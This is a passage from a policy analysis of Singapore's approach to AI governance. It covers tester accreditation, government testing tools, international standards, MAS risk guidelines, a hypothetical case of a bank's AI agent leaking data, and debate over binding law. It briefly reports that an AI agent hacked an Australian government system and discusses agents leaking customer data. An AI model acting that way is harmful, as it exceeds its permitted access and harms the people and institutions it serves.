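Teo had announced the accreditation scheme in May. The foundation checks a firm's technical skills, finances, capacity and track record, including its commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe.

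The foundation already knew most of these firms. AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan tested nine of the 13 products in the latest Sandbox group. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it promotes the market it is supposed to judge. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the foundation as a subsidiary of IMDA, which wrote the guidelines the foundation checks firms against.

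That is reasonable for a new market with few qualified firms, but as the market grows, a body more independent of IMDA should take over accreditation. Enterprise Singapore (EnterpriseSG), the trade ministry's board for business development and standards, would be a natural choice because it already leads an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI.

Unlike the testing firms, the taskforce will share intelligence on new attack techniques within the infocomm and media sector and help strengthen the sector's critical systems. IMDA expects it to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

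### Testing the government's own AI

GovTech has separate tools for public agencies. Its Litmus tool tests an agency's AI application for safety problems, usually before launch, and its Sentinel tool screens the application's inputs and outputs during use. Neither tool accredits anyone or tests products for the private market.

Litmus and Moonshot overlap the most, since both test apps built on language models. The division between public and private users is not strict either. Changi General Hospital is public, and NTU's medical school also used the Sandbox to test a voicebot that trains students to talk to patients.

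Agents will probably increase the overlap. The government is running trials to learn how to use them responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). GovTech will therefore need to test for many of the same leaks as the AISI. Teo could ask GovTech and IMDA to share test cases and report failures in the same way. Model builders such as AI Singapore could use the same test cases.

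### How testing feeds diplomacy

Testing gives Singapore something useful to offer larger countries. IMDA does most of the diplomatic work, sometimes with the AISI or EnterpriseSG, and ministers announce the larger initiatives.

In April 2026, IMDA and EnterpriseSG proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming. The international committee on AI standards was meeting in Singapore at the time, its first meeting in Southeast Asia. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) traces the proposal to AI Verify, the first starter kit and the Sandbox. If other countries adopt the standard, companies that already test the way IMDA recommends will have less to change when they sell abroad.

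The standard is meant to make results easier to repeat and compare. The test with Korea, published two months later, shows how difficult that is for agents. The two institutes used the same tasks, models, criteria and judge but still got different scores. To be useful for agents, a standard would also have to specify the tools an agent can use and how the simulated user behaves.

Singapore has also hosted two meetings to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The first, on 26 April 2025, brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments and led to the original Singapore Consensus, according to the Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on 18 and 19 May 2026.

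The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out in July 2026, led by Casper, Mindermann and a third writer. The first edition covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The second adds preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention alone has not stopped the growth in incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

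IMDA provided four of the secretariat's seven members, and Lee Wan Sie was on the steering committee. The lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, so IMDA organised the work but did not control the text. One contributor came from AI Singapore, and another was affiliated with both NTU and A*STAR.

The other contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Few documents on AI safety have support from both sides of the US–China rivalry. However, the contributors took part as individuals, so their employers have made no commitments. The list also includes people from the UK, Japanese and Korean safety institutes but nobody from a US government agency.

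Singapore has a leading role in the ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance and is the lead member for AI in an ASEAN group on digital trade standards. IMDA and EnterpriseSG describe both roles and the testing standard as parts of one effort. They also held a workshop with the American National Standards Institute to train ASEAN members in AI standards. IMDA invited members of the ASEAN working group to observe its red-teaming challenge, where they could see how apps behaved in languages more relevant to their governments than English, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

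IMDA also deals directly with companies. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft in June 2026, which CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported on the 12th. The two will do joint research on agents, build tests for multilingual safety and share information, according to TechNode Global. The Singapore AISI will join them in exploring how governments and infrastructure operators could access the most advanced models for safety and security testing. IMDA and Microsoft will write a white paper on this.

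Access may be the most valuable part of the agreement. In the test with Korea, the institutes used models available through standard developer APIs. Researchers can learn little about unreleased models from such tests. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome, though, so IMDA should consult other model developers and independent researchers before it settles on a policy.

In October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for a global AI watchdog. His proposal was far more ambitious than anything IMDA has agreed with its partners, since neither the joint tests nor the Singapore Consensus obliges a country or company to act on the results. A watchdog would need tests that rival governments trust. Singapore can offer methods and experience, but two friendly institutes using the same tasks still got noticeably different scores. Until they can explain that gap, such tests are better suited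 to finding problems than to proving that a company or country has broken a rule.

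## What can the authorities compel, and how do outsiders judge the approach?

IMDA's AI governance frameworks are voluntary, so it can't punish a company for ignoring them. To force a company to change an AI system, the government has to use broader laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), or go through the company's sector regulator.

### IMDA's voluntary frameworks

IMDA has published three sets of guidance under the name Model AI Governance Framework. The first, published in 2019 with a second edition in 2020, advises companies on internal oversight, human involvement in AI decisions, the running of models and communication with users. IMDA added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the agent framework as the first comprehensive guide of its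 kind in the world.

Under the agent framework, companies should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. They should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can see. Skipping these steps is not an offence in itself. Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked in May 2026 what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that it would watch how sectors use agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but it did not say what would prompt enforceable standards.

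The ministry had been just as cautious in February, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. When another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the frameworks, MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards were still developing. That is a fair reason not to require a particular test score, but a weaker reason to leave simpler duties voluntary, because a regulator can check without a benchmark whether a company tells people they are talking to an agent.

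### The laws that bind

Four regulators and the police have binding powers that can apply to AI:

| Area | Authority | Binding law | Guidance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) | PDPA | Advisory guidelines on personal data in AI systems (2024) |
| Finance | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Banking Act and other financial laws | AI risk management guidelines (2026) |
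| Health | Health Sciences Authority (HSA) | Health Products Act | AI in Healthcare Guidelines, with the health ministry (updated 2026) |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Cybersecurity Act | Guidelines on Securing AI Systems (2024) |
| Online crime | Police | Online Criminal Harms Act | None specific to AI |

The regulators use these powers. Lim How Khang, in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, cites penalties totalling S$1 million that the PDPC imposed over the SingHealth data breach, and S$27.45 million that MAS collected from nine financial institutions in July 2025. Neither case was about AI. The authorities issued a directive to Meta under the Online Criminal Harms Act in September 2025 over impersonation scams, and by early 2026 they had sent three more to Meta, Apple and Google.

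In health, the HSA exempts selected public healthcare institutions from the normal licensing and registration requirements for AI medical software they developed themselves. In return, clinicians must oversee the software, and the institution must vouch for its quality system and notify the HSA before deployment. In cybersecurity, designated providers of foundational digital services may have to follow codes and standards and report incidents, even if they host the service abroad.

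People who suffer harm can also sue. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in May that courts can apply the ordinary law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) to AI. But Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) point out in *Governing intelligence* that Singapore has no product liability law. Someone harmed by an AI system may therefore struggle to win damages if the company took reasonable care and had no contract with them. Cai asked whether the government would consider strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, and the ministry said it was still studying whether there were gaps.

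### The new rules for banks and insurers

MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after consulting on them from November 2025 to January 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, controls across a system's life cycle, management of risks from other companies' AI, and measures in proportion to the risk.

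MAS is phasing in its AI risk management guidelines. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS will also ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

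These guidelines have more force than IMDA's frameworks but less than a law. Breaching MAS guidelines is generally not a crime and brings no civil penalty, according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*. But MAS can require an institution to fix the problem and can count poor observance against it when assessing its overall risk, so banks have a strong incentive to follow the guidelines.

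The timetable is the weak point, because banks have two years to put life-cycle controls in place and AI agents will probably change a great deal before then. Institutions can already use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026 with a consortium of 24 members, including banks and insurers. MAS should still set an earlier date for agents that can move money or see customers' records.

### If a bank's agent leaked personal data

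Suppose a bank buys an AI customer-service agent from a software company. In December 2026 the agent sends one customer's address and recent transactions to another customer, with no attacker involved.

The PDPC could investigate the leak and fine the bank under the PDPA, which governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. MDDI lists the PDPC as a separate agency, but the Act designates IMDA as the commission. IMDA would therefore have binding powers over the leak, although it has none to enforce its own framework for agents.

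MAS could act because it supervises the bank. Its AI guidelines would not yet be in effect, but banks already have a duty of secrecy under the Banking Act, and MAS has older guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk. If the same leak happened in December 2028, MAS could also examine who in the bank was accountable for the agent and how the bank had controlled the agent's risks. The bank could not simply blame the supplier. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions answer for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop or run.

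The CSA would probably have little role unless there had been an attack. The customer could sue the bank for breach of contract or negligence, though a small leak may not cause enough loss to make that worthwhile.

The Singapore AISI would have no part in enforcement, but it could still help, since its joint test with South Korea covered this kind of leak. MAS and the PDPC should give the AISI anonymised records of real cases like this, so that its researchers can turn them into tests for other banks to run before launch.

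### Is a general AI law coming?

The government has moved from having no visible plans for a horizontal AI law (one covering all sectors) to openly considering one. In 2024, Allen and colleagues saw no indication that such a law would come soon. In its May 2026 strategy update, the Singapore Government committed to assessing the need for one and said it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". It also said that testing its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first had been useful.

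The MP Alex Yeo then asked what would make regulation necessary. In July, MDDI (2026) replied that it would consider how people deploy the technology, the nature of the harm, and whether existing measures work. These considerations are sensible, but so broad that no company could use them to predict whether its product will face new rules. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as those about jobs. MDDI pointed to the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which will apply whether or not an employer uses AI, and made no commitment on oversight. It has since referred to the same reply in answering a question about tighter requirements for agents.

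Pressure grew in the autumn. An AI agent had hacked an Australian government system in June, and at least three MPs put questions to the government about it, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). Ministers made a series of statements:

- On 17 September, Josephine Teo wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of standards and safeguards, as Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reported.
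- On 2 October, Teo called for stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI, according to Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*.
- On 6 October, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported. The next day Tan Kiat How said it was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.
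- On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, told Parliament that someone must always answer for what an agent does.

The aviation comparison sets a high standard, because airlines have to follow safety rules and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. The Singapore measures Teo cited were AI Verify, the AISI and the Model AI Governance Frameworks, and companies don't have to use any of them. Teo did say that the safeguards would take time, but if the government is serious about the comparison, it will have to make some of them compulsory.

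Lau was replying to Tin Pei Ling, an MP who had proposed a registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and what it may do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes three projects under way. MAS is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep a record that auditors can inspect. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's Domain Name System, which matches website names to addresses, could also identify agents. GovTech is building an internal register of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. The government will consider later whether it needs a national registry.

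None of these statements promised a general AI law. Binding rules for particular uses, through regulators such as MAS and the HSA, look more likely in the near term. Such rules would fit how Singapore has legislated so far, and each regulator already knows its sector.

### Is the light touch a favour to business?

Most of the detailed assessments from outside government come from people in Singapore, several of them at Singapore Management University (SMU).

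In a 2025 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Manoj Harjani described Singapore's approach as a balancing act between credibility abroad and practical experiment at home that avoids committing to rigid laws. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a response in the same journal by the director of SMU's Centre for Digital Law, describes the light-touch approach as "a political and economic settlement" that helps Singapore attract capital and technology. It argues that by keeping rules voluntary, Singapore has chosen to let companies build the infrastructure largely on their own terms. It also rejects the idea that innovation needs protection from government, since public investment built much of the AI industry.

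Lim, who teaches law and computer science at SMU, replies in a Tech for Good Institute article that argues for assurance, meaning evidence from tests and checks that a system behaves as claimed. Lim argues that a small, open economy can't use its own laws to change how companies build the most advanced models, but it can enforce existing law, legislate quickly when a gap appears, and ask companies for proof that their systems are safe. The ride-hailing company Grab was the institute's founding donor and has an obvious interest in how Singapore regulates AI. However, the article gives Lim's own views, and Lim openly acknowledges the approach's weaknesses.

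Both accounts are partly right. The government openly wants Singapore to be an AI hub, so it clearly has an economic motive. But a policy can suit business and still protect the public, and the fines and directives already on record suggest that the state does not simply defer to companies. The Issues response ends with a moderate proposal, a sector-based "hardening" of the rules. The MAS guidelines are a first step in that direction.

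### Can fast laws make up for soft ones?

Allen and colleagues say the government's ability to intervene quickly is an important difference between Singapore and countries where new laws take longer. Lim gives the example of a ban on deepfakes of election candidates in online election advertising, which Parliament took about five weeks to pass in late 2024. In 2025, Parliament gave police the power to order banks to restrict a person's account if a scammer seems likely to get the money.

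Lim concedes that the system moves fastest on harms such as scams, which are easy to see, and has most trouble with a failure inside a widely used model or an AI-enabled attack from abroad. There may then be no company in Singapore that deployed the system and no sector regulator clearly responsible for the problem. After the Australian hack, this worry is no longer only theoretical. A law that takes five weeks is also of little help if the damage is done in an afternoon, so the government should decide in advance which agency would lead and what it could order a foreign developer to do.

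### Who chooses what to test?

Singapore regulates AI lightly and relies heavily on testing, so the value of its approach depends a lot on which systems are tested. Companies volunteer for the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, so a company that suspects its chatbot is unsafe can stay away, and those with careful teams and decent products have the most reason to join. The results therefore can't show how safe AI products in Singapore are on average.

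The Sandbox is also small. By the time it had tested its 30 applications, public officers alone had created more than 31,000 bots on AIBots, a government platform for building custom assistants. Most of those bots are probably simple and don't need an outside tester, and companies also test products privately, but the Sandbox can have reached only a tiny share of the AI systems in use.

Lim responds that voluntary tests can become requirements in practice when government buyers, insurers and business customers start asking for them. This could work well for large suppliers, but it will do much less for a free consumer app that no procurement team examines. Sector regulators should require independent tests for a short list of high-stakes uses, such as agents that make payments or tools that recommend drug doses. IMDA could also publish how many companies apply to the Sandbox and how many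 withdraw, along with their test results.

### IMDA as promoter and regulator

*Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026), a case study for the International Science Council, describes IMDA as driving both AI governance and industry adoption. It gives strong institutions as a reason for Singapore's success and does not present IMDA's two jobs as a conflict. The study is mostly favourable, and its account of the institutions is unreliable in places. For example, it gives SNDGO a current role and confuses the 2019 framework with the one for generative AI.

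The combination has advantages, because an agency that works with companies every day is more likely to write guidance they can follow, and companies may be more willing to tell it about failures. It also creates a temptation to go easy on firms the agency wants to attract. That matters little while the frameworks are voluntary, because there is nothing to enforce, but it would matter much more under a general AI law. If Parliament passes one, it should give enforcement to an office that has no targets for investment or adoption and publishes its decisions. MAS has imposed large penalties while also promoting Singapore as a financial centre, but a new AI regulator would not start with MAS's decades of supervisory experience.

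### Could other countries copy it?

Other countries can easily copy the documents and tools. AI Verify is open source, and Allen and colleagues see Singapore's influence in the 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They are less sure whether the whole approach would work in a larger country with different institutions. Singapore is small and rich, one party has governed it since independence, and its officials are used to working out policy with industry.

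Lim agrees that Singapore's approach may not be a universal template and puts enforceable digital laws first among the lessons for others. The order is important because, although the voluntary frameworks are easier to copy, companies could ignore them at little risk in a country without a working data protection authority or a strong financial regulator.

A test in Singapore saves a company money only if customers and regulators abroad accept the result. Lim warns that if each country in the region demands its own audit, providing proof becomes another compliance cost.

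Singapore came third in the 2025 Global AI Index, which measures investment, innovation and implementation. According to Allen and colleagues, it also came first in the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness. Both rankings are evidence that Singapore can build and use AI, but they don't establish how well it governs AI. Judging that would take different evidence, such as how often AI systems cause harm, how quickly regulators respond and whether companies fix the problems testers find.
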